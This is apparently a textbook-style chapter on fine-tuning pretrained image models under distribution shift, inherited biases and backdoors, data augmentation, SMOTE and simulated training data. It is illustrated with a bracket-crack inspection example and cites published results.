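In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argued that full fine-tuning can spoil good features, and illustrated this with a two-dimensional linear model. In a version of this model for the brackets, *x*₁ measures how dark a crack looks and *x*₂ measures how brightly its edge glints. The correct severity score is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. The pretrained body computes one feature, *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, with *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, and the head multiplies it by *v*, so the ideal head is *v* = 2. Edges never glint under the lamps at the first factory, so *x*₂ is zero in every training picture. One picture with *x*₁ = 1 and a score of 2 can represent them all.

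With frozen features, the model can fit this picture only if *v* = 2. It then also scores glinting edges correctly, although the training data contained none.

Full fine-tuning with a new head that starts at *v* = 0 can adjust *v*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ to reduce the loss (*vb*₁ − 2)². The loss does not depend on *b*₂, so *b*₂ stays at 1 while *v* and *b*₁ rise. If the steps are very small, *v*² − *b*₁² keeps its initial value of −1, so training ends at about *v* = 1.25 and *b*₁ = 1.60. Their product is 2, which fits the training picture, but the model now gives glints a weight of 1.25 × 1 = 1.25 instead of 2. Training changed the feature only in the direction that the examples covered, so no single value of *v* can now give both directions the correct weight.

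Training the head first avoids the problem here, because fine-tuning then starts at *v* = 2, where the loss is already zero, and changes nothing. Averaging the frozen and fine-tuned solutions equally gives *v* = 1.62 and *b*₁ = 1.30, so the weights are 1.62 for glints and 2.11 for darkness. The averaged model does better than the fine-tuned one on new pictures and slightly worse on the old ones.

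All this assumes the pretrained feature was good. If *b*₂ had been 2, frozen features would have given glints a weight of 4, while fine-tuning would have given them 2.5, which is closer to the truth.

The same thing happens with more dimensions. If the body is a matrix *B*, the gradient of the squared error on one example is

$$\nabla_{B}\,(v^{\top}Bx-y)^2=2\,(v^{\top}Bx-y)\,v\,x^{\top}$$

Fine-tuning does not change the feature *Bu* for any direction *u* at right angles to every training input *x*, because *x*ᵀ*u* is zero. A few training examples span only a few directions. Kumar and colleagues proved that, even with perfect pretrained features, fine-tuning from a random head leaves some error on shifted inputs, whereas frozen features leave none. By this account, stopping early does not help, because the error is present throughout training.

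The theorem covers only linear networks, so the group also tested deep networks on ten distribution shifts. In one, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs and paintings. In another, they trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe.

| Method | Accuracy on the training distribution | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
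| Frozen features | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Frozen features did better on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were two test sets whose makers had tried to copy the original as closely as possible. Frozen features led by 24 points on the shift from sketches, and without it their mean advantage drops from 7 points to 5. Even when the group used shifted data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, frozen features stayed ahead, by 67.1% to 61.3%.

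Evidence for the proposed mechanism is more mixed. On one collection of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary test images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted features moved less, as predicted, but only by 11%. In the linear model, features in new directions do not move at all. Training the head first cut both distances by about 94%, so it may help mainly by keeping the whole body close to its pretrained state.

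### Newer results with few labels

These experiments each used at least 20,000 training examples, so they provide little evidence about training with few labels. Older work that Kumar and colleagues cite found that frozen features could outperform fine-tuning with very few examples, even without a shift, but that fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than about 30 examples per class.

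Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, found that full fine-tuning beat frozen features on average, even with at most ten training examples per class. They drew 600 small tasks from each of ten datasets, including satellite images, fungi and diseased leaves. With CLIP's image encoder, frozen features averaged 77.2%, full fine-tuning 81.0%, LoRA 81.2% and the best of the seven more elaborate methods 82.3%, each with a margin of error of about one point. The advantage of full fine-tuning over frozen features was largest for diseased leaves and crude line drawings, at about 8 points, and was only 0.4 points for flowers.

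In a separate paired comparison on 6,000 tasks, LoRA scored 77.7% and full fine-tuning 76.8%, with no significant difference on six of the ten datasets. The paper's figures are hard to reconcile with its premise that full fine-tuning consistently beats methods such as LoRA. They support the weaker conclusion that plain fine-tuning comes close to the elaborate methods and clearly beats frozen features on ordinary test data.

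The choice of pretrained model mattered more than the fine-tuning method. With full fine-tuning, average accuracy ranged from 68.9% for an older network pretrained on ImageNet to 85.3% for DINOv2-base, which was pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images. No model was best on every dataset. CLIP beat DINOv2-base on aircraft (78.8% to 70.3%) but did worse on fungi (54.8% to 74.9%). CLIP starts from the class names, and Luo and colleagues attribute its weakness on fungi to Latin species names that rarely appeared in its training captions. Comparing two or three pretrained models is therefore a better use of scarce validation labels than comparing ten ways to fine-tune one.

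Even simple fine-tuning requires a learning rate and a number of passes through the data. On one satellite task with a single labelled image per class, changing these settings moved accuracy between about 20% and more than 60%, and the best values differed from task to task. Cross-validation did not find them reliably with so few examples. The group instead trained a model *h*ᵢ with each of *N* combinations of settings and averaged their scores:

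$$S(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i(x)$$

On satellite images, a small DINOv2 model fine-tuned with different settings averaged 60.0%, and the best setting reached 71.0%. Averaging all the models' prediction scores gave 70.7% without any validation labels. The benchmark's "plain full fine-tuning" is a combination of many fine-tuned models, so a developer who trains only one should expect lower accuracy.

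The benchmark results contradict the advice to freeze the body just because labels are few. They don't settle what to do when the inputs will also shift, because every task drew its training and test images from the same dataset. Luo and colleagues name shifted test data as a direction for later work. For a developer who expects a shift, training the head first and then all layers is still a sensible default, since it did best on both shifted and unshifted data in 2022 and takes little extra computation. Comparing it with frozen features on a few labelled pictures from the new site would show whether it still does better there.

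Newer evidence on shifted data comes from radiology. Ulrich Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, pretrained two networks on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans. They then fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on another with different hospitals, scanners or patients, for seven such pairs. The task was segmentation, which means outlining an organ or lesion, rather than classification. They measured it by the Dice score, the overlap between the predicted outline *X* and the correct one *Y*:

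$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|X\cap Y|}{|X|+|Y|}$$

The pretrained convolutional network scored 84.4 out of 100 on data like its training data and 74.9 on the shifted data, so it retained 88.8% of its performance. A network trained from scratch scored 70.4 on the shifted data and retained 87.4%. If the pretrained network had also retained 87.4%, it would have scored about 73.8. So roughly 3.4 points of its 4.5-point advantage on the shifted data come from better segmentation in general, and only about 1.1 from a smaller loss under the shift.

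Other pretrained models did not show even that. Merlin scored 70.5 on the shifted data, almost the same as training from scratch, and CURIA scored 62.7. In classification, pretraining raised the AUROC of the group's transformer (a network that relates all parts of a scan to each other) by 8.3 points but made their convolutional network worse than training from scratch. Ulrich Harsy and colleagues suggest that learning to fill in missing parts of a scan gives a convolutional network features better suited to outlining than to judging the scan as a whole. Training one model from scratch is therefore a useful comparison, even when people expect pretraining to help.

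Ordinary validation accuracy may also not be enough to decide how long to train. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, trained small image transformers to copy the attention maps of a pretrained one, which record how strongly each part of an image draws on the others. Across 15 runs, models trained for longer kept a larger share of their accuracy under a distribution shift (a correlation of 0.978). Stopping when validation accuracy levelled off ended otherwise identical runs up to 145 passes through the training data apart, often before this share had finished rising.

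The result may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning, where earlier work cited by Ponnock found that robustness declined as training went on. That work measured robustness as how far a model's accuracy under new conditions exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Ponnock's trend is also negative by this measure. Because this measure can disagree with plain accuracy under the new conditions, a developer should compare stopping points by their accuracy on labelled pictures from those conditions, if there are any.

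### What pretraining can repair

The choice of measure also matters for deciding whether pretraining protects against a shift at all, because a pretrained model usually does better everywhere. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, separated the two effects. When one plots accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on ordinary data for many models trained from scratch, the points often lie close to a line, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A model's effective robustness is its height above this line:

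$$\text{ER}=\text{Acc}_Q-\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_P)+b\big)$$

Acc_P and Acc_Q are its accuracies on the training and shifted distributions, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *a* and *b* describe the line.

The group drew this line through 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared 55 pretrained models with it. On sketches of the same objects, some pretrained models were far above the line. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, none exceeded it by more than 1.8 percentage points, although the largest had a billion weights and was pretrained on two billion captioned images.

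Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem about logistic regression. If the training inputs span only part of the input space, and the loss has a minimum, gradient descent from initial weights *w*₀ ends at

$$\hat{w}=w_{\text{data}}+\text{proj}_{\perp}\,w_0$$

The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the initial weights at right angles to every training input, and training leaves it unchanged for the same reason as in the linear example above. Pretraining can therefore affect predictions only for inputs outside the span of the training data, meaning inputs that are not linear combinations of the training inputs.

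A pretrained model may handle the glinting edges at the second factory better, because they are new. The yellow and grey trays were already in the training images, and a classifier that relies on their colour does so because colour predicts the training labels. Pretraining on other images, however many, does not change that. The theorem concerns the directions spanned by the training examples. When these examples are few, many ordinary pictures also lie outside their span, which is one way to understand why pretraining helps so much with scarce labels even without a shift.

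To test the idea on deep networks, the group altered ImageNet in four ways. Two of the shifts stayed within the support of the training distribution:

- In one, half the training images carried a colour tint specific to their class and the rest a random tint, while all test images had random tints.
- In the other, half the classes were four times as common as the rest in training, and the ratio was reversed in the test.

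The other two shifts introduced random tints or upside-down images, neither of which appeared in training. The group fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained transformer, sometimes training the head first. The pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to the first two shifts but substantial effective robustness to the other two. Varying the strength of the bias in the first two made no difference.

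Real shifts mix both kinds, so the group trained a classifier to tell original ImageNet images from shifted ones, and used it to divide the shifted images into those that could have come from ImageNet and those that could not. For sketches and artistic renditions, pretraining helped much more with the images that could not have come from ImageNet. It did not help with either part of ImageNet-V2, perhaps because those images are harder rather than different in kind.

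If a classifier has learned a bias from the task's own data, the developer has to change those data or the training. One option is to retrain only the head on data with equal numbers from each group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on satellite images, with test images from later years and few training examples for some regions. Pretraining and rebalancing each raised effective robustness for the region where the classifier did worst, and using both raised it further. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, which suggests that they address different causes.

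The most useful experiment for someone with few labels concerned hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. Models trained on CelebA did badly on the group they classified least accurately, probably because they partly relied on sex to predict hair colour, and pretraining hardly helped. The researchers then took a few photographs of women and made a copy of each, edited to show the other hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 of these images produced a more robust model than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA, even though the small set contained no men. Networks trained from scratch on the edited pairs were also robust, but needed many more pairs to become accurate. Balancing the number of photographs in each group worked less well than editing.

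For the bracket classifier, the corresponding data are easy to collect without editing, since a developer can photograph each bracket once on a yellow tray and once on a grey one. The method works only for biases that someone has noticed. Editing images adds a further risk because it can leave traces. If a developer painted cracks onto sound brackets but never removed cracks from damaged ones, the traces would predict the label.

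### Inherited biases and backdoors

The weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged can also contain faults. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) point out in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that if the pretrained weights of a linear classifier respond strongly to a pattern orthogonal to all the new training data, fine-tuning does not reduce that response. The pattern also has no effect on validation accuracy if the validation images lack it.

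To measure this in deep networks, the group planted a known fault. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, pretrained on the result and then adapted the network to new tasks whose images had no squares. Their measure was the share of correctly classified images that the network got wrong once the square was added:

$$\Pr\big[\,C(T(x))\neq y \,\mid\, C(x)=y\,\big]$$

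Here *C* is the classifier and *T* adds the square. With frozen features, the fault carried over to every task tested. It also carried over with full fine-tuning, but less strongly. Surprisingly, its strength after transfer did not depend on how many pretraining images contained the square.

Salman and colleagues then put the square on training images of every class in the new task, so that it no longer predicted the class. This removed the fault with full fine-tuning but not with frozen features. Kumar and colleagues' accuracy figures do not reflect this advantage of full fine-tuning. A developer who knows of an inherited bias should include examples that contradict it and fine-tune the whole network.

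Biases that nobody planted carry over in the same way. Standard ImageNet models associate a yellow disc with tennis balls and a mesh pattern with chain-link fences. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such models on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles that has neither class. Overlaying the disc or the mesh on test pictures still skewed the fine-tuned models' predictions, whereas models trained on CIFAR-10 alone were not sensitive to them. They also pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones on data where most old people were men and most young people were women. After they adapted it to a set of women only, half old and half young, it still judged men as older. With frozen features, even adding equal numbers of old and young men did not remove the bias.

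Somebody may also plant a fault in a pretrained model on purpose. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that a supplier of trained networks can include a backdoor. The network performs as well as any other on the customer's training and validation data, but misbehaves on inputs that contain a pattern the attacker chose. Salman and colleagues recount that the network can remain highly sensitive to the pattern after a customer adapts it to a different task. Developers with few labels are especially exposed because they depend most on weights that other people trained.

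Newer findings give little reason to expect a short round of fine-tuning to remove such faults. When Luo and colleagues fully fine-tuned a model on a few examples per class, the weights of each block moved a distance of only 0.01 to 0.07, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 for LoRA. They think full fine-tuning does not overfit because these changes are so small. The small changes probably also leave most of what the pretrained model learned in place, including its biases, though Luo and colleagues did not test this.

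A developer can check a model for backdoors and for reliance on suspect features, but each check has gaps. The simplest is the overlay test that Salman and colleagues used. The developer adds a suspect feature, such as a tray colour, a timestamp or a camera maker's logo, to test images and sees whether the predictions change. This takes no new labels, but it detects only the features that someone thinks to try, and an attacker would choose an unlikely one. Automated scans for backdoors look for a small change that sends most images to the same class, and can miss triggers of any other form.

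A second pretrained model from an unrelated source provides another check. The developer trains a head on each model and has a person inspect the inputs on which they disagree. A backdoor in one model is unlikely to exist in the other, but both may well share ordinary biases, because many developers pretrain on the same public images. The developer can also download the weights from their original publisher and compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the published one. A match rules out tampering after release, but not a fault already present at release.

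The publisher of a large model is often the only party able to examine its pretraining data, and publishers vary in what they check. Ulrich Harsy and colleagues removed 88,477 scans that overlapped with test datasets or known benchmarks, because the overlap would have inflated later scores. They did not audit the model's performance across patient groups or test how biased pretraining data would affect it, and they describe such audits as essential before clinical use. A hospital that fine-tunes the model would have to audit it itself, with labelled scans from each group of its own patients.

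## Augmenting the real examples

Photographing each bracket on both a yellow and a grey tray, as the previous section suggested, stops the tray's colour from predicting the label. Augmentation can do the same in software. If *T* stands for a random alteration that keeps the label, the training procedure now tries to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{T}\,\ell\big(f(T(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

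The training program usually alters a picture in a new way each time it feeds the picture to the network, so photos of 60 cracked brackets can become many thousands of different pictures. These still show only the same 60 brackets, and none will contain a kind of crack that the originals lack.

The method relies on the label surviving the alteration. In terms of the deployment distribution *Q*, this means that

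$$Q(y\mid T(x))=Q(y\mid x)$$

for every alteration the program might choose. An inspector at the second factory would have to give the altered picture the same label as the original. The choice of alterations is also a guess about which inputs will occur there. Darkened pictures help to prepare a network for weaker lamps, but upside-down pictures are of little use if a guide rail always holds the brackets the same way up.

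The most common alterations are geometric changes, such as mirroring, rotating and cropping, and changes to brightness, contrast or hue. The standard crop for ImageNet keeps a random region covering 8% to 100% of the picture's area and resizes it to a fixed number of pixels. A network may learn to cope only with the alterations it was trained on. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which training on some kinds of blur failed to help with others. Similarly, a picture darkened by software lacks the grain of a photograph taken in weak light, so it may be a poor substitute for one.

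### mixup and AugMix

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed averaging pairs of training examples together with their labels:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Mixup blends two training images and their labels, with λ as the weight on the first. If λ is 0.7, blending a photo of a cracked bracket with one of a sound bracket gives an image labelled 70% "cracked" and 30% "sound". The program draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. When α is 1, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. When α is smaller, most values lie near 0 or 1, so one image dominates the blend. Mixup assumes that class probabilities change linearly as one example is blended into another.

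On CIFAR-10, mixup cut the error of a medium-sized network from 5.6% to 4.2%, and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, from 25.6% to 21.1%. It helped much more when many labels were wrong. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half the CIFAR-10 training labels at random, the final error was 44.6% with ordinary training and 12.7% with strong mixup. But mixup raised the error of a small network for recognising spoken commands from 10.3% to 11.3%. Each of these datasets had at least 50,000 examples, so the results are weak evidence of how mixup performs with a few dozen.

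Averaging two examples of one class can produce a mislabelled example when another class lies between them. Suppose inspectors accept brackets that are 5 mm thick and reject those of 4 or 6 mm. Averaging a 4 mm bracket with a 6 mm one then gives a 5 mm bracket labelled "reject". *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) gives a case where mixup fails to minimise the error on the original examples, but also proves that mixup succeeds under mild conditions.

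Mixup can also shift predicted probabilities. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) considers a logistic model with one input, where 25% of examples at *x* = −1 are positive and 75% of those at *x* = 1. Ordinary training reproduces these percentages exactly, but if the two values of *x* are equally common and λ is uniform, the model trained with mixup predicts 74.8% at *x* = 1 instead of 75%.

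AugMix combines several altered copies of the same picture, so it can keep the original label. The program builds three chains of one to three random operations each, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colours. It averages the three results with random weights *w*ⱼ, then blends the average with the original picture:

$$\tilde{x}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{j=1}^{3}w_j\,C_j(x)$$

Here *C*ⱼ is a chain and *m* is another random number between 0 and 1. A single long chain could make the picture unrecognisable, but blending keeps it closer to the original.

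The program makes two such blends of each picture and adds a consistency term to the loss:

$$\ell\big(p_0,y\big)+\mu\cdot\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=0}^{2}\text{KL}\big(p_k\,\Vert\,M\big)$$

The network predicts probabilities *p*₀ for the original and *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the blends. *M* is the average of all three, and μ sets the weight of the term. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, so the term is zero when all three predictions agree.

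Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression faults, at five strengths each. They kept operations that resembled the test corruptions out of training. Their error rates, averaged over four network designs, were:

| Training method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring and cropping only | 29.0% | 55.6% |
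| Cutout (blanks out a patch) | 30.2% | 56.1% |
| CutMix (pastes in a patch of another picture) | 30.3% | 55.5% |
| mixup | 23.5% | 52.6% |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 38.3% |

This is strong evidence that varied alterations can help with faults the network never saw in training. However, software also generated the test corruptions, so the experiment doesn't show how well AugMix prepares a classifier for a new factory or hospital. AugMix is still a strong baseline, and generated images have not consistently beaten it, as a later section describes.

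### SMOTE for tabular data

Nobody can rotate a row of sensor readings, so tables need a different method. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, create new examples of the rare class by interpolation. For a rare example *x*ᵢ, the program finds its five nearest neighbours within the same class, picks one of them, *x*ⱼ, at random, and places a new example on the line between the two:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x_i+\lambda(x_j-x_i),\qquad \lambda\sim U(0,1)$$

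Suppose one cracked bracket came from a 40 kN press stroke lasting 2.0 seconds, and its neighbour from a 44 kN stroke lasting 2.4 seconds. With λ = 0.25, the new example has 41 kN and 2.1 seconds. The paper's pseudo-code differs slightly from its text because it draws a separate λ for each column, so the new point can fall anywhere in the box with the two examples at opposite corners.

The older remedy was to repeat the rare examples, which led decision trees to draw a tiny region around each one. Chawla and colleagues compared this method with SMOTE on mammogram data with 260 abnormal examples and 10,923 normal ones. The trees trained with SMOTE were smaller and recognised more of the abnormal examples than those trained with heavy repetition.

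*A point process model for rare event detection* (2022) points out that SMOTE ignores the common class, so its new examples can be ambiguous where the classes overlap. SMOTE would also go wrong on the thickness example above. It also works poorly when the rare class is very small. With only six cracked brackets, the five nearest neighbours of each are all the others, however different their cracks.

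*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 papers, gives little reason to try SMOTE first. Of those papers, 37 propose a SMOTE-family method. In their own papers, the new methods beat plain SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies, however, found that the gains from oversampling shrink when developers use a strong learner and tune the decision threshold. Oversampling also distorts predicted probabilities, which a later section covers. The reviewers therefore want new generators tested against two simpler remedies: giving rare examples a larger weight in the loss and tuning the threshold.

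From a random sample of 300 applications, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% oversample the whole dataset before splitting it. AI agents classified the applications under the group's written rules, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The mistake is serious because it inflates the test score. If a random fifth of the data goes into the test set, each of a synthetic training example's two parents has a 20% chance of being there, so about 36% of these examples have at least one parent in the test set. Developers should split the data first and augment only the training part. The same rule applies to altered pictures.

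### Alterations that change the label

Altering an example can make its label wrong. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. Mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side and reverses the metal token that marks left or right, which doesn't affect the label "pneumonia" but makes "collapsed left lung" wrong. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) prove that such alterations bias any network that fits the augmented training data perfectly, because fitting a wrong label means giving a wrong answer.

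The standard crop is a poor choice for the brackets. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) notes that the average crop covers 54% of the picture. If a tiny crack is equally likely to be anywhere in the picture, 46% of the crops will miss it but keep the label "cracked". Some of these crops will show little but a stain or the tray, which teaches the network to treat stains and trays as signs of a crack.

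Resizing causes a separate problem at the second factory, where any scratch longer than 1 mm is a defect. Cropping a picture to half its area and enlarging the crop to full size makes a 0.8 mm scratch look 1.13 mm long. The altered picture is still labelled "sound", although an inspector who judged it by its apparent scale would reject the bracket.

Some classes tolerate stronger alterations than others before the label is destroyed. Balestriero and colleagues tested six pretrained networks on cropped ImageNet pictures. On average, the networks began to fail when less than about 30% of the picture remained. They still recognized some classes from 8% of the picture, but their accuracy on others began to fall at around 50%. Using one crop setting for all classes therefore gives some classes many more usable examples than others.

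### Harm to particular classes

Developers can miss this unevenness because they usually choose the strength of augmentation by average accuracy. Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet 20 times with each crop setting. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

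The harm also carried over to a new task. When the group trained a head on frozen features to recognise species of animals and plants, cropping during pretraining reduced accuracy on one of the 10,000 classes from 70% to 30%. A developer who downloads the pretrained model with the best average accuracy may therefore get one that is bad at the class they need.

These are the worst cases among many classes, and because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, choosing the largest drops afterwards exaggerates the typical harm. In a statistical test at the 95% level, the group found that cropping failed to improve 4.5% of classes for ResNet-50, 1.0% for a small image transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Changing the label can't be the whole explanation, because weight decay also affected classes unevenly, and it only discourages large weights without altering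 any pictures.

Some of the apparent harm comes from faulty labels. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, repeated the experiment and also scored the networks with newer labels that allow several correct answers per picture. With the original labels, accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% as cropping became stronger, but with the newer labels it was highest under the strongest cropping. For the 50 classes whose accuracy fell most under the original labels, the average drop shrank from 5 percentage points to 1 under the newer ones. Some of the harm was real, since 37 classes still lost more than 4 points under the newer labels.

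The group looked at which classes the networks confused. About 53% of the confusions were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard, and 16% involved classes that are practically identical. The remaining 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

A close crop of a car may show only a wheel, so the network learns to label wheels as cars. Accuracy then falls for the class "wheel", but the misleading training pictures belong to the class "car". This suggests weakening the augmentation of the class that is wrongly predicted more often. Kirichenko and colleagues did this for 50 classes, choosing for each the crop strength that gave the fewest false positives and false negatives in total. Balestriero and colleagues had instead stopped cropping the classes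 that lost accuracy.

| Cropping in training | All 1,000 classes | 50 worst-affected classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class (keeps at least 8%) | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class (keeps at least 60%) | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for classes that lost accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted for 50 classes with more false positives | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

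On the affected classes, the adjustment recovered 2.4 points of the 5.2-point gap between strong and mild cropping, and it lowered the overall score by only 0.1 points. The group chose the settings from mistakes on ImageNet's validation pictures and probably measured the scores on the same pictures, so the gain on new pictures may be smaller. The result is still useful for the brackets. If stained but sound brackets start to trigger alarms, the developer should first check what the crops of cracked brackets contain.

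Other augmentations have similar effects. Kirichenko and colleagues found that random colour changes often harm classes that differ mainly in colour or texture. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines whether methods such as mixup also affect classes differently. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a training method that reduced these effects on five datasets.

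### Objects that look larger in training

Random cropping can also create a mismatch between training and use. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, traced one to the usual way of preparing ImageNet pictures. Training resizes a random region to 224 × 224 pixels, whereas testing resizes the whole picture so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts out the central 224 × 224.

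Take a square picture and an object that spans a fraction *a* of its side. If the training region is also square and its side is a fraction σ of the picture's side, the object's size in pixels is

$$r_{\text{train}}=\frac{224\,a}{\sigma},\qquad r_{\text{test}}=256\,a,\qquad \frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}}\approx 1.14\,\sigma$$

An object that spans a quarter of the picture is 64 pixels wide in testing. In training it is 79 pixels wide if the region covers half the area (σ ≈ 0.71), and 198 pixels wide if the region covers 8% (σ ≈ 0.28). The object looks larger in training whenever σ is below 0.875, which is the case for about three-quarters of the regions. Since the program draws the area σ² uniformly between 0.08 and 1, the average of σ is

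$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1-0.08^{3/2}}{1-0.08}\approx 0.71$$

The average ratio is therefore about 0.8, so objects look roughly 20% smaller in testing than in training.

The obvious fix is to enlarge the test pictures by a factor of 1/0.8, or 25%, which would mean crops of 280 pixels instead of 224. Touvron and colleagues enlarged the picture and the central crop together, so that the crop did not cut off more of the object. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels was 77.0% accurate when tested at 224, 78.4% at 288 and 76.6% at 448. The best size they tried, 288, was close to the predicted 280.

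Larger pictures also change the numbers that reach the network's last layers. The group therefore fine-tuned the classifier and the normalisation layer before it on training pictures prepared the same way as the test pictures. This raised accuracy to 79.0% at 384 pixels. A follow-up by Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) applied the method to another family of networks and found that the gains held on ImageNet-V2.

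The improvement might instead come from the extra detail in larger test pictures. To check, the group trained a network with crops of a fixed size. Its accuracy rose only from 74.6% at 224 pixels to 75.2% at 256, and fell to 71.7% at 384, so random resizing accounts for most of the effect. Accuracy at 224 pixels was also 2.4 points lower without random resizing, so correcting the mismatch was better than dropping the augmentation. The correction doesn't remove the harm to particular classes, however, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that harm even though they trained at 176 pixels and tested at 224.

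### Choosing augmentations

The description of the operating conditions is a good place to start, because each expected variation suggests an alteration.

| Expected at the second factory | Possible alteration | Risk to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker lamps | Darken and add grain | Hairline cracks disappear |
| Trays of either colour | Recolour the tray | None if the bracket stays unchanged |
| Oil stains on 15% of brackets | Paste in stains from real pictures | A stain covers the crack |
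| Same camera, two sizes of bracket | Shift slightly, without zooming | A crack near the edge leaves the picture |

An inspector can then label about a hundred altered pictures without seeing the originals. If the new labels often differ from the original labels, the alteration is too strong. This check takes an afternoon and catches the worst mistakes before training.

Next, the developer trains the classifier with and without each alteration, keeping everything else the same, and compares the results on real, unaltered validation pictures. The developer should count false positives and false negatives separately for each class and each important condition. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly recommend training a second model with milder augmentation to see which confusions the stronger setting adds.

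With few labels, percentages are too coarse for comparing two classifiers. If the validation set has 40 cracked brackets, each one changes sensitivity by 2.5 percentage points. Counting the brackets on which the classifiers differ is more informative. Suppose an alteration leads to eight new misses and one new catch. If the alteration had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. But checking ten alterations on five groups makes 50 comparisons, and two or three of those will look this uneven by chance. The developer should therefore repeat the training with new random starts before trusting such a result.

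An alteration that still harms an important class should be removed or weakened, even if it raises the average score. Some groups, such as hairline cracks at the bolt hole, may be too rare to appear in the validation set. For these, the inspector has to judge the alterations, and any that often hides such a crack should be left out of training.

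## Producing examples by simulation

Augmentation cannot produce a kind of crack that is missing from the real pictures, but a simulator can, because the developer decides what each picture contains. A program for the bracket camera would start from the bracket's three-dimensional design file, choose a size and, for some brackets, add a crack of a chosen length and depth. It would then place the bracket on a tray, add lamps and oil stains, and compute how much light reaches each pixel of a simulated camera. If the program added a 1.4 mm crack, the picture would be labeled "defective" under the second customer's rule.

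Write *s* for the part of the scene that decides the label, *e* for everything else (lamps, tray, camera), *R* for the renderer and *h* for the labelling rule. A simulated example is then

$$x=R(s,e),\qquad y=h(s)$$

The same scheme works for other kinds of data. For radio signals, *s* is the type of modulation (the way a transmitter encodes bits in a wave), and the program adds simulated noise and distortion. For network traffic, engineers can build a small test network, run ordinary software and known attacks on it, and label each connection by the program that made it.

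### Sources of mismatch

Simulated data can differ from real data in appearance, sensor noise, content and labelling convention.

The look of a simulated image depends on the renderer, which may make steel too clean and its shadows too sharp. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on finding and classifying objects in images, including a method called PASTA. PASTA's developers observed that fine detail varies less in synthetic images than in real ones, probably because the textures are less varied. Their method randomly changes the strength of an image's spatial frequencies but keeps the information about where edges lie. This made detectors trained on synthetic images noticeably better on real ones.

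Sensor noise includes grain, lens blur and compression faults. A rendered picture has none of these unless the developer adds them.

Content means which scenes occur, how often and in what combinations. A program might crack half the simulated brackets when the presses crack 10% of real ones. This is label shift, which a developer can correct by rescaling the classifier's output. The program might also scatter cracks evenly over the bracket when real ones mostly start at the bolt hole. Rescaling can't correct this error, because it changes what cracked brackets look like.

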